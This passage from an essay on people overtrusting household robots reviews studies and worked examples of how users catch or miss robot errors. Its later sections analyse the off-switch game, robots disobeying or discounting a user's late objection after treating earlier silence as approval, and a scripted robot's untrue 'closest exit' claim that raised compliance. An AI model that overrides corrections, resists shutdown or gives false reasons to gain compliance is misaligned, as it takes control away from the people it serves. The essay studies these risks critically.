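People also often misjudged what kind of failure they had seen. When asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't match their video, mostly because they described lapses and mistakes as physical trouble. Someone who thinks a robot picked up the wrong object because its gripper is clumsy might watch for drops and collisions, and not notice the next time it chooses the wrong object.

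The loss of trust didn't last. After the two successful videos, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People who had seen only a failure in the first video still gave it a slightly lower average score than the others, 3.88 compared with 4.58. But two good performances are weak evidence that the robot has stopped misreading requests, especially if the requests it misreads are unusual.

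### From betting on a robot to living with one

The videos in which the robot made a mistake before binning the bottle most closely match the tablet example. A robot that clears away the tablets along with the dishes has done what the man asked, but also something he didn't want. When the robot threw away a stapler before it binned the bottle, viewers' confidence in it still rose. Across all the videos that ended in success, Violette and colleagues found no detectable difference between those with an earlier failure and those without one, though with about 30 people per group they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the man may give more weight to the clean table than to the missing boxes, if he notices they are gone.

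If people at home respond like these viewers, they will be only slightly more alert to the next mistake after a robot infers the wrong goal. They would be more careful after it dropped a glass, even though the glass may matter less than the tablets.

We can't tell from the experiment how many wrong goal inferences users would catch. The viewers had no way to stop the robot, and Violette and colleagues point out that giving them one might change the results. The viewers also didn't own anything in the videos, and they would have a much better reason to object if they saw their own thermos go into the bin.

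The bets also covered only whether the bottle would end up in the bin. A viewer could reasonably expect the robot to succeed at this next time and still not want it near their belongings. A smaller loss of confidence in that one task therefore doesn't mean that people would tolerate the mistake in their own homes.

The experiment may make people look more alert than they would be at home, because viewers learnt after each bet how much money they had left. Anyone who had bet on the robot therefore knew it had failed by the time they bet again. The man gets no such message when his tablets go into the cupboard, and he may not find out until he misses a dose.

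A robot that chooses the wrong object may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood the request but misidentified what its camera sees. Both errors look the same to a person watching, but a robot that has misunderstood what its user wants may repeat the error with every similar request.

### When the error takes time to show

A viewer of the thermos video could in principle spot the error in a moment, but other wrong goals become visible only over a longer period. In the pilot tests for the online maze, for example, some participants followed the endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes.

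Robinette and colleagues also tried two robots that drove in circles. When one circled a single obstacle, people needed several laps to realise that it had failed. When the other circled a large area, even a perfectly attentive person couldn't tell until it had completed at least one lap, because the first lap looks the same as a sensible search. This could take several minutes.

Participants also missed the failure of the robot that kept driving into a wall, perhaps because they didn't know what a collision looked like in the simulation.

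For the main experiment, Robinette and colleagues chose failures that people could recognise, but a few participants still missed them. In the version with a cash bonus, 42 people went back to a robot that had failed, and six of them wrote that they had not realised it performed poorly. For three of the six, the robot had stopped in a corner with no exit. In the emergency version, two of the 31 people who went back gave this reason. These counts come from written comments, so they may leave out people who missed the failure but wrote about something else.

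Unlike most home users, the participants in the maze didn't know where the exit was. The man knows where he wants his tablets, but he can still struggle to tell whether the robot is making a mistake when its plan has several stages. If the robot lifts the boxes, it might be about to wipe the table underneath them, and he can't rule that out until it carries them away.

Novices also seem to look for the wrong signs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised robots exploring an area and explained why they stepped in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot stopping or failing to make progress. One experienced participant gave the robot time to explore and then stepped in because its route was inefficient. The signs novices rely on appear when a robot has a lapse, but not when it makes steady progress carrying tablets to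 the wrong place.

### Deciding to step in

Some people see that a robot's goal is wrong and still don't stop it. Several of Salem's guests thought that the robot's requests were odd and carried them out anyway. In deciding whether to interrupt, a person can weigh the chance of an error against the trouble of speaking up:

chance that the robot is wrong × loss if it is > cost of interrupting

Suppose the man from the earlier example, who stands to lose 12 points if the robot is wrong, thinks he would lose 1 point by interrupting it. He should speak up if he thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the robot is wrong. He will therefore keep quiet if he thinks it is 95% likely to be right, but ask what it is doing if he thinks it is only 85% likely to be right. Someone who overtrusts a robot can thus notice something strange and still say nothing, because they assume there must be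 a good reason for it.

Operators who are responsible for a robot take control when it performs badly. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave people a robot that they could switch between autonomous and manual modes, and made the autonomous mode less reliable at certain points. These drops affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. Robinette and colleagues, comparing this study with their own maze experiment, note that Desai's operators typically stopped using autonomous modes that performed poorly.

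Even so, operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. The same project also found that people trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation, according to a report on the grants website Grantome. One possible reason is that they saw fewer of its errors. If this also happens at home, a person who stops watching a robot may trust it more as a result, and then watch it even less.

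*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), a later experiment, measured trust while people were operating the robot instead of at the end. It also tested the effect of displaying the robot's confidence level. Yanco, a member of the team, reports in her talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that this feedback helped operators choose better between manual and autonomous control without changing how much they trusted the robot. It also added to their workload and made them switch modes more often.

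In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a robot in an everyday setting, people reacted to 97.67% of recorded errors and volunteered information about the error in 58.14% of cases. This is encouraging evidence that people notice errors, but reacting to an error is much easier than stopping it, and someone who only laughs at the robot or comments on what it has done leaves the error in place.

The reactions were also slow, taking 18.81 seconds on average. The standard deviation was nearly twice that, so many people must have reacted quickly while a few took a very long time. After several errors, people physically helped the robot in 69% of interactions, but in 46% they disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. The percentages suggest only about 13 such interactions, and people sometimes did both. Repeated failure seems to make people more willing to help but also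 more likely to stop paying attention.

A robot could help people decide whether to stop it by signalling that something has gone wrong. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that people's views of a robot depend partly on whether it shows awareness of its failures. A robot can detect that it has dropped a glass, but if it has misread what its user wants, its checks will show that everything went to plan, so it won't report a failure.

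Researchers also know little about how people react when a robot actually damages property or injures someone, as Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*. Higher stakes should make people more willing to interrupt the robot, but someone frightened of its moving arm may hesitate to go near it.

### Operators and people at home

Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from people assigned to supervise a machine, and some findings apply to homes better than others. Complacency probably carries over, because it affects beginners as well as experts and appears when people have other things to do, as they nearly always do at home. A home user will also see the robot work for months, compared with two hours in the flight simulator.

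The finding that operators take control of an unreliable robot is a weaker guide to what the man at the table would do. Desai's scenarios deliberately kept people's attention on how well the autonomous mode was working, and they could switch to manual control whenever they wanted. The man isn't on duty as an operator, he may not know how to stop his robot, and he may be unable to get up quickly.

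On the other hand, he knows what he wants better than any operator could. He doesn't need to be taught that his tablets belong on the table, whereas someone monitoring a flight simulator has to learn what a malfunction looks like. This advantage shrinks if he has memory problems, or if someone else may have given the robot instructions that he doesn't know about.

More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning think that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce how complex systems will behave from experiments on simple tasks. A kitchen is much simpler than the work settings they discuss, but it is less orderly than a laboratory, with visitors, pets and half-finished jobs. Figures such as the 20 minutes that complacency took to appear therefore shouldn't be read as predictions about homes.

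### Acting in time

How much time a person has to intervene depends on the harm. If the robot puts the tablets in a cupboard, the man has until his next dose to get them back, provided he knows where they are. If it is about to pour hot water over someone's hand, he may have a second to stop it.

*Mirror Eyes* (2025) comes closest to directly measuring how people catch a robot's wrong action. Thirty-three people watched a robot and could stop it with a spoken command when it made a mistake. The researchers compared ordinary robot eyes with "mirror eyes" designed to make the robot's behaviour easier to understand. When the error came in the first step of a task, people said stop after an average of 5.52 seconds with the ordinary eyes and 4.66 seconds with the mirror eyes. The slowest took 12.73 and 9.44 seconds, respectively.

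According to *Mirror Eyes*, people can stop an error before the robot completes it only if they interpret the robot's action or intention correctly and recognise that it doesn't match the intended goal. The times show how quickly people can do both when they are watching for errors. They don't show how often people catch errors, or how someone would respond if the robot had worked well for months and they were busy reading.

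People also tend to wait before they correct a robot by hand. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), participants often took hold of the robot only when it was near its goal. Their decisions depended on the robot's path so far, its current position, and several features of its movement. So people seem to gather evidence before they step in, which helps them avoid false alarms but leaves less time to prevent harm.

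Human corrections also don't always help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were used to controlling robots by hand supervised a simulated robot while it learnt three tasks. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. However, telling a robot to stop takes much less skill than steering its arm, and the man only has to stop the robot to keep his tablets on the table.

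People also have more time to stop a robot if its movement reveals its goal early. Roboticists call movement legible if an observer can quickly tell the robot's goal from it. Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish this from predictable movement, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Suppose the tablets are just to the left of a glass. The most direct reach for the tablets looks almost the same as a reach for the glass until the last moment. A legible reach would swing out to the left, which takes slightly longer but shows early that the robot isn't reaching for the glass.

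Dragan and Srinivasa's method assumes that an observer expects a robot to move efficiently. A swing to the left would be a wasteful way to reach the glass, so it is evidence that the robot wants the tablets. The observer is therefore doing goal inference on the robot:

P(robot's goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | robot's goal) × P(robot's goal)

The planner scores a movement by the probability the observer would assign to the robot's actual goal as the movement unfolds, with more weight on the early part. It then searches for a high-scoring path that stays fairly close to an efficient one.

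The formula also shows how overtrust can delay recognition even when a robot moves legibly. Suppose the first two seconds of the reach are ten times as likely if the robot is going for the tablets as if it is going for the glass. A man who initially saw a 30% chance that the robot would take the tablets will now be 81% sure that it is doing so. If he trusted the robot so much that he put the chance at 5%, the same movement will make him only 34% sure. He will probably wait for more evidence, and by then the robot may have picked up the boxes.

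In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that novice users could infer a robot's goal significantly better when the robot moderately exaggerated its movements. When it exaggerated too much, its path became confusing and people grew less confident about what it was doing.

Legible movement is particularly useful against wrong goals because the robot doesn't have to detect that its goal is wrong. The movement makes the goal visible, and the person can compare it with what they wanted. But the movement shows which object the robot is reaching for, not necessarily what it will do with it. For example, a reach for the tablets looks the same whether the robot is going to wipe underneath them or put them in a cupboard.

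Legible movement also helps only someone who is looking. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and increased their trust and comfort. These benefits are compatible for a person working side by side with the robot. But the added comfort could lead the man at the table to go back to his newspaper, and then he won't see the arm swing towards his tablets.

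## What a robot learns when nobody corrects it

When the man lets his robot put the tablets in the cupboard, he leaves one error uncorrected. If the robot learns from its user, it may also treat his silence as approval and become more likely to do the same thing the next evening. His low catch rate then lets errors through and helps produce new ones.

### Learning from a push

Engineers have usually treated a person's push on a robot arm as a disturbance. The arm gives way for safety, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what they want. In their main example, a robot carries a mug high above a table, and a person who fears the mug will fall and break pushes the arm down.

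The robot rates each possible path by adding up its features, such as how close it keeps the mug to the table, after multiplying each by a weight. It knows the features but not the weights the person would choose. After a push, it bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person had in mind. Then it adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

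The constant α sets how much a single correction changes the weights. If the robot's path scores 2 for closeness to the table, the person's path scores 5, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.3. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the mug lower.

Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm started out by tilting the cup, holding it too high or moving it over a laptop. People used much less force and time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it went back to its old path after each one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the non-learning arm's at 1.7.

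However, the researchers had shown participants the robot's path and the correct one beforehand, and had told them to get the robot to follow the correct one, so nobody had to work out that the robot had the wrong goal. The study shows that a robot can learn well from corrections, but not how often people at home would correct it.

If nobody pushes the robot, the person's estimated path is the same as the robot's. The difference is zero, so the weights don't change and this robot learns nothing. It would put the man's tablets away again the next evening, but with no more confidence than before.

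That is true of the simplified rule but not of the theory behind it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the full version, in which the robot assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and revises it according to the force the person applies. That force can be zero, which is more likely when the robot is already doing what the person wants, so a robot that used the full version would grow more confident whenever people left it alone.

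Because the robot learns weights rather than one particular path, what it learns also carries over to other situations. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot that someone has corrected to stay closer to one table will also stay closer to a second. A false lesson could spread in the same way, for instance from the supper table to a bedside table with an inhaler on it.

### Doing nothing as a choice

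*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) brings many kinds of human behaviour into one framework, including demonstrations, spoken instructions, pushes and use of the off switch. The robot treats each behaviour as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people tend to choose options with better results.

With an off switch there are two options: the person can press it, which leaves the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it finish. The framework gives the probability of doing nothing as

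P(does nothing) = e^(β × value of finishing) / (e^(β × value of finishing) + e^(β × value of stopping))

where β is higher for people who choose the better option more reliably. Take the earlier scores of 6 for clearing the right things, −6 for clearing the wrong ones and 0 for stopping, and set β at 0.5. A man who wants the tablets left alone will then let the robot finish only about 5% of the time, while a man who wants them cleared will do so about 95% of the time. On these assumptions, each silence makes it 20 times as likely, relative to the alternative, that the robot has the right goal.

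Jeon and colleagues focus on what a robot should learn when someone presses the switch, which is that whatever it was about to do was very bad. The same formula also covers the person who leaves the switch alone, which will happen far more often in a home.

They also note that it is risky for the robot to assume which options the man had, because it can't observe them. If he doesn't know how to stop his robot, or can't get to it in time, he would have been silent whatever he wanted, so the robot should learn nothing from his silence.

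A robot can also infer people's preferences from the state of a room. Jeon and colleagues describe work by Shah and others in which a robot finds a spotless carpet and infers that people avoid walking on it. By the same reasoning, a robot could infer from three boxes of tablets standing on a table every day that somebody wants them there, which might have prevented the error. The method uses the state of the room when the robot arrives. If the robot kept making such inferences for months, it would find the tablets in the cupboard and could mistake the result of its own error for the man's preference.

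### How quickly silence becomes confidence

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much depends on the assumed catch rate. The robot considers two goals. Under goal A, the man wants everything cleared, and under goal B, he wants only the dishes cleared. It gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and acts on A. It also assumes that he would correct a wrong goal with probability q = 0.9 and would never correct a right one. If he stays silent *n* times in a row, the probability of A becomes

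P(A | *n* silences) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

Now suppose that the man really catches only 20% of errors like this, because he usually reads while the robot works. The robot's confidence and the confidence that the evidence justifies soon move apart:

| Silences in a row | Robot's confidence in A, assuming q = 0.9 | Justified confidence, with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 95.9% | 74.5% |
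| 3 | 99.96% | 82.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95.6% |

After three evenings, the robot estimates the chance that it has the wrong goal at about one in 2,300, but the actual chance is almost one in five. The robot would need about ten silent evenings with this man to justify the confidence it reached after one.

A designer could easily arrive at a figure like 0.9 in good faith. People testing a robot in a laboratory usually know what it should do and are watching it, as they were in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues. If the designer measures how often these testers correct the robot and builds that rate into the product, the robot will treat a man behind a newspaper as equally likely to correct it.

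The calculation also assumes that each silence is independent evidence, as does the formula that Jeon and colleagues give for combining several signals. But the man may keep quiet every evening for the same reason, such as a belief that his daughter told the robot to put the tablets away. In that case, the second and third silences add nothing to the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses a related problem with pushes, which can together form one message, so that a robot loses information if it interprets each push separately.

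A robot should still learn from silence. If the man caught nine errors in ten, the robot could rightly be almost sure after a few quiet evenings. A robot that learnt nothing from silence would stay 70% sure, and would have to keep either asking the same question or taking the same risk. Even with a catch rate of 20%, three silences should raise its confidence by 12 percentage points.

### Could the robot allow for an inattentive user?

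The robot could estimate how vigilant its user is and give silence less weight when the user seems less vigilant. It could learn about the goal and the user's vigilance together.

Suppose the robot starts with an even chance that the man is watchful, and catches 90% of wrong goals, or oblivious, and catches none. Its 70% for goal A and 30% for goal B then split into four cases:

| What the man is like | Probability at the start | After a very long silence |
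|---|---|---|
| Wants everything cleared, watchful | 35% | 41% |
| Wants everything cleared, oblivious | 35% | 41% |
| Wants only the dishes cleared, watchful | 15% | almost 0% |
| Wants only the dishes cleared, oblivious | 15% | 18% |

After many silent evenings, the robot can practically rule out a watchful man whose tablets keep disappearing against his wishes. The other three kinds of man would all have stayed silent every time, so the robot can't tell them apart, and their relative probabilities don't change. The robot's confidence in goal A therefore levels off at about 82%, however many evenings pass.

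This is better than 99.96% because the robot stays unsure enough to have a reason to ask. But the 82% depends on the robot's initial guess about whether the man was oblivious. If it had put the chance at 10% instead of 50%, its confidence would have levelled off at about 96%. It could not have discovered the bad guess no matter how long he stayed silent, because a satisfied user and one who never looks are equally silent.

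The robot therefore needs other evidence of how closely the man is watching. It could record how often he reacts when it drops something or stops halfway, since it can detect those failures itself. But people seem to notice slips and lapses more readily than mistakes. If the man always spoke up about a broken glass, the robot would assume he catches most of its errors and read too much into his silence about the tablets.

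A camera could show whether the user was watching, which would at least let the robot disregard his silence when he wasn't. His silence could still mislead the robot when he was watching, because some people see a robot put the wrong object in a bin and think it has succeeded. Losey and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot also learns how much its user trusts it, and this estimate might help the robot judge how closely he is checking.

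The most direct way for the robot to find out whether a man is satisfied is to ask him. A dissatisfied man can then say no, provided that he thinks about the question.

### When it pays a robot to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has reason to let a person overrule it. The researchers were concerned that a machine built to achieve a goal will have an incentive to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their solution is a robot that aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

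The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative, and the person knows it but the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U given what the robot believes.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

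A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result of waiting is therefore U or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, waiting is always at least as good as acting or switching off. Its advantage over acting is

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)]

which is the average harm that the person prevents. The advantage is zero only if the robot is certain that the action does no harm.

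In an invented example, putting the boxes away is worth +10 to the man with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits and he decides correctly, he gets the +10 and avoids the −30, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The 6-point difference comes from avoiding a 20% chance of losing 30.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for people who make errors. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their model of a fallible person, though, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. Someone who wrongly allows an action worth −30 about 5% of the time would wrongly allow one worth −1 about 48% of the time.

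An overtrusting person can err in a different way. If the man says "yes, fine" without looking up, he will approve a disaster as readily as a trifle. The original game doesn't include this person, but a small extension does. Let *t* be the probability that he approves without checking, and assume that he otherwise checks and decides correctly. Waiting is then worth

*t* × E[U] + (1 − *t*) × E[max(U, 0)]

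and its advantage over acting shrinks to

(1 − *t*) × E[max(−U, 0)]

With the same figures as before:

| Chance that he approves without checking | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Waiting is still never worse than acting, as long as asking has no downside. But questions take time and can be irritating. If each one takes 1 point from the man, the robot should stop asking once *t* exceeds about 83%. The robot therefore has less reason to consult him the more he trusts it, even though a trusting user is the least likely to catch its errors in any other way.

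Approval without checking can also make asking worse than doing nothing. Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −30. Acting is worth −10 on average, so without the man's guidance the robot should leave the boxes alone. Asking is worth 5 − 15*t*, where *t* is the fraction of the time he approves without checking, so its value is negative when *t* is more than a third. If the robot doesn't allow for this, it will ask, receive an automatic yes and take an action it had expected to do harm.

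*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. According to the paper, the original game's assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs are typically unrealistic. The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. The man may not know this if he can't see the boxes behind the plates. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers versions in which the players don't see everything.

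If nobody corrects a robot, it can become so confident that it has no reason to ask a person before acting, even if that person would have checked carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the benefit of waiting for a person's decision falls towards zero as the robot becomes certain of the action's value. They warn that a robot that is too confident about that value will be hard to correct, and one that is not confident enough will be ineffective.

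In the earlier example, after three silent evenings, the robot puts the chance that it has the wrong goal at about 0.04%. If a wrong goal loses 30 points, the robot will calculate that asking a careful man is worth about 0.013 points, so almost any penalty for asking will outweigh the benefit. At the justified chance of 18%, asking him would be worth about 5.4 points.

### When a correction comes late

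If the man finally tells the robot to leave his tablets alone, it may not obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives an order at each step and a robot that takes whichever action best fits its estimate of what the person wants, even if that means disobeying. Since people sometimes give poor orders, a robot with an accurate model of its user can do better than one that always obeys.

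As the simulated robot learnt more, it obeyed fewer orders, until it followed only those that were best for the person. An ideal assistant should do this, but it is dangerous if the robot has become confident for bad reasons.

Take the robot after three silent evenings again, and let it assume that a man who wants everything cleared would still object by mistake 1% of the time. On the fourth evening, the man objects. The robot compares two explanations:

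- He wants everything cleared, kept quiet three times and has now objected by mistake: 0.7 × 0.99³ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0068.
- He wants the tablets left alone, missed the error three times and has now caught it: 0.3 × 0.1³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.00027.

The first explanation is about 25 times as likely by the robot's figures, so it still assigns a 96% probability to his wanting the tablets cleared. If the robot had used his true catch rate of 20%, the same objection would have lowered that probability to 18%. Because he stayed silent earlier, the robot discounts the first clear instruction he gives it.

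Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of people are bound to be wrong in places. A robot that stopped when told to would avoid this particular error, but only if the person told it to stop.

According to one result, a robot that acts on the single estimate that best fits a person's orders will choose the same actions even if it misjudges how reliable those orders are. The error scales all the estimated weights up or down together, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong catch rate may therefore matter less for such a robot.

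Similarly, in the tablet example, silence leaves goal A the most likely whether the robot assumes a catch rate of 90% or 20%. But the robot must also decide whether to ask and whether to believe an objection. Those decisions depend on how far ahead the most likely goal is, and assuming the wrong catch rate has a large effect on that lead.

### Goals that the robot has never considered

So far, the right goal has been among those the robot considers, but it could be missing. The man keeps his tablets on the table as a reminder, and the robot may have no concept of an object being useful because it is visible. It might know only about tidiness, speed and the risk of breaking things.

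Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting damage, so they advise designers to err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If its list of features is complete, it should pass nearly every time. If it often fails, a feature is probably missing, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, the robot did better with this test than without it.

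Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study the same problem with real robot arms. Most learning methods pick whichever of the robot's possible goals best explains what a person did. Their method also measures how well the best goal explains it, which they call situational confidence. If this confidence is low for every goal, the robot can conclude that the person cares about something its possible goals don't include.

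When someone pushes the arm, the robot compares the effort they used with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features in its model. If the person shoves the arm hard to one side and the cup also ends up slightly lower, they probably weren't trying to lower the cup, because a gentle push down would have done that just as well. The robot therefore barely changes its weights, whereas an ordinary learning robot would wrongly infer that the person wanted the cup closer to the table.

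In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm that held a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot's model included as a feature, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Its model did not include keeping the cup away from people's bodies, and when they demonstrated this, the robot correctly had low confidence in every goal.

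But the method failed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from people's bodies now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop instead. The man's robot could make a similar mistake. If he pulls its arm back from the tablets and a glass is beside them, the robot might learn to be more careful with glasses.

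Bobu and colleagues write that a robot can sort out such cases only with much more human input, enough that no goal on its list can explain all of it. They also point out that a longer list makes the problem harder to detect, because the robot can then find some explanation for almost anything. This complicates the advice to include extra features, because they make the right goal less likely to be missing but its absence harder to notice.

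Both methods work only if the person acts. The test from Milli and colleagues needs orders, and the correction method from Bobu and colleagues runs only when the robot senses a push. If a robot also treats silence as evidence, a missing goal becomes even harder to detect, because "he wants everything cleared" fully explains the man's silence, and nothing in the robot's data suggests that he cares about anything else.

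### A possible loop between silence and trust

These effects could reinforce each other. Silence makes the robot more confident, so it asks fewer questions. The man sees a robot that no longer seems to need his help, trusts it more and pays less attention to it. He then misses more of its errors, and the robot counts each one he misses as further approval. The evidence for the steps differs a lot:

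| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Silence makes the robot more confident | It follows from the formulas, if designers count silence as evidence |
| A confident robot asks or defers less | The analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the simulations by Milli and colleagues |
| A robot that asks less wins more trust | Plausible, but with little direct support |
| People who rely on a steady machine watch it less closely | Experiments on complacency, mostly with simulated automation |

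The third step is the weakest because fewer questions might raise trust or lower it. A question could make a robot seem careful to one person and incompetent to another. In the project by Desai and colleagues, which provides the closest evidence, people trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation, but that doesn't show whether people would trust a robot more if it stopped asking questions.

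Studies of how robots learn from people have also been too short to reveal a loop. In the experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues, each person attempted each task twice with each robot. To observe the loop, researchers would have to leave a learning robot for weeks with people who are busy with other things, and record the robot's questions and errors together with the people's trust and corrections.

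The same loop is useful when the robot has the right goal. A robot improves when it learns to stop asking whether to put the plates in the dishwasher, and its user can reasonably stop watching it load them. The loop does harm only when the robot started with a wrong goal that its user hasn't noticed, but the robot gets the same data in both cases.

It can also break if the man misses a dose, searches the kitchen and puts the boxes back on the table. This is a correction, even though it comes a day late and he says nothing to the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes that people make to a robot's surroundings as such a signal. To learn from it, the robot would have to connect the boxes on the table with what it did the evening before. Otherwise, it will probably put the three boxes away again, because it is almost certain that he wants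 the table cleared.

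## Ways to bring reliance into line with reliability

It is easy to make people rely on a robot less. If the man's robot broke a glass every evening, he would soon clear the table himself. It is harder to get him to stop the robot when it reaches for the tablets and still leave the plates to it. A measure that does this widens the gap between two shares:

gap = P(person goes along | robot is right) − P(person goes along | robot is wrong)

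In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, people followed good advice 92.7% of the time and bad advice 79.8% of the time, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Raising both figures by five points would leave the gap the same. Most tests of the measures below recorded only how many people followed a robot that had already made an error, so they can show that a measure changes what people do, but rarely that it does so in the right cases.

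### Explanations that nobody checks

A robot that gives reasons should be easier to judge. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested this with 240 people in a simulated office. On the way to a meeting room, the robot led each person in a figure of eight around some cubicles. Then an emergency began. A crowd of animated figures ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right, and the two exits were equally far away. Only the robot's message differed between groups:

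| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment in the same simulation) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ...because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ...because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ...because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

The claim about the closest exit doubled the share of followers compared with the bare invitation, and it was untrue. A statement like this is evidence only if the robot is more likely to make it when it is true:

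odds after the message = odds before × P(message | true) / P(message | false)

This robot was scripted to make the claim whether or not it was true, so anyone who knew that should have ignored it. The participants didn't know, but they had just watched the robot get lost, which was a reason to doubt what it said about exits.

"Because I am a robot" is an empty reason. Nayyar and colleagues borrowed the idea from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people complied more with requests that only sounded as if they came with a reason. In their own study, the empty reason did not work significantly better than an invitation with no reason. The evidence that a false reason works is much stronger.

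About as many people followed the robot when it gave a longer message describing its camera and its knowledge of the building (39%) as when it gave the one-line version (42%). The longer message also added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

Better explanations would give people something they could check. The more transparent version of the health-care robot that contradicted a user's memory came close to this by citing its records, which mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account. Wang and colleagues found that this made fewer viewers think the user had made an error (22%, compared with 50% for the less transparent robot) and more think somebody else had changed the robot's information (35%, compared with 5%).

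Viewers' decisions changed less. Of the 88 people who saw the less transparent robot, 61 (69%) would have taken the medicine when it told them to, compared with 52 of the 88 (59%) who saw the more transparent one. That 10-point drop could easily be due to chance, but a real effect of this size is also plausible. If people who blamed each cause had followed the robot at the same rate in both versions, the change in blame alone would have lowered the share by about 15 points. The study was too small to distinguish between these possibilities, since its margin of error runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 24.

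People therefore still overtrusted the robot at both levels of transparency, as Wang and colleagues conclude, although the fuller explanation may have reduced their overtrust. The video never showed which time was correct, so we can't say whether the explanation would have helped people tell a correct reminder from an incorrect one.

### Apologies, promises and denials

Trust repair is anything a robot does after an error to regain trust. It is useful when people have stopped trusting a reliable robot. But an apology doesn't improve a robot's map or its estimate of what its user wants. If the robot is as likely to fail as before, trust should stay low, and an apology that restores it produces overtrust.

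*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used the online version of the office evacuation. In the emergency, 71% of people followed a robot that had guided them well, but only 24% followed one that had taken a detour. When the robot apologised or promised to do better straight after the detour, the share of people who followed it didn't rise significantly. When it used almost the same words in the emergency, as people chose an exit, they followed it about as often as the robot that had made no error.

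The message "This exit is closer" also worked. The robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants didn't try to check.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. After an early message, 23% of people followed the robot, compared with 70% after a late one. When the late message disappeared after three seconds, 53% followed the robot. Without an emergency, timing made no clear difference.

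Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 of their 558 participants from these figures for failing to identify the robot's message afterwards. Somebody who walked straight to the exit sign would probably have missed a late message and been excluded, so the true effect of a late apology may be smaller than these results suggest.

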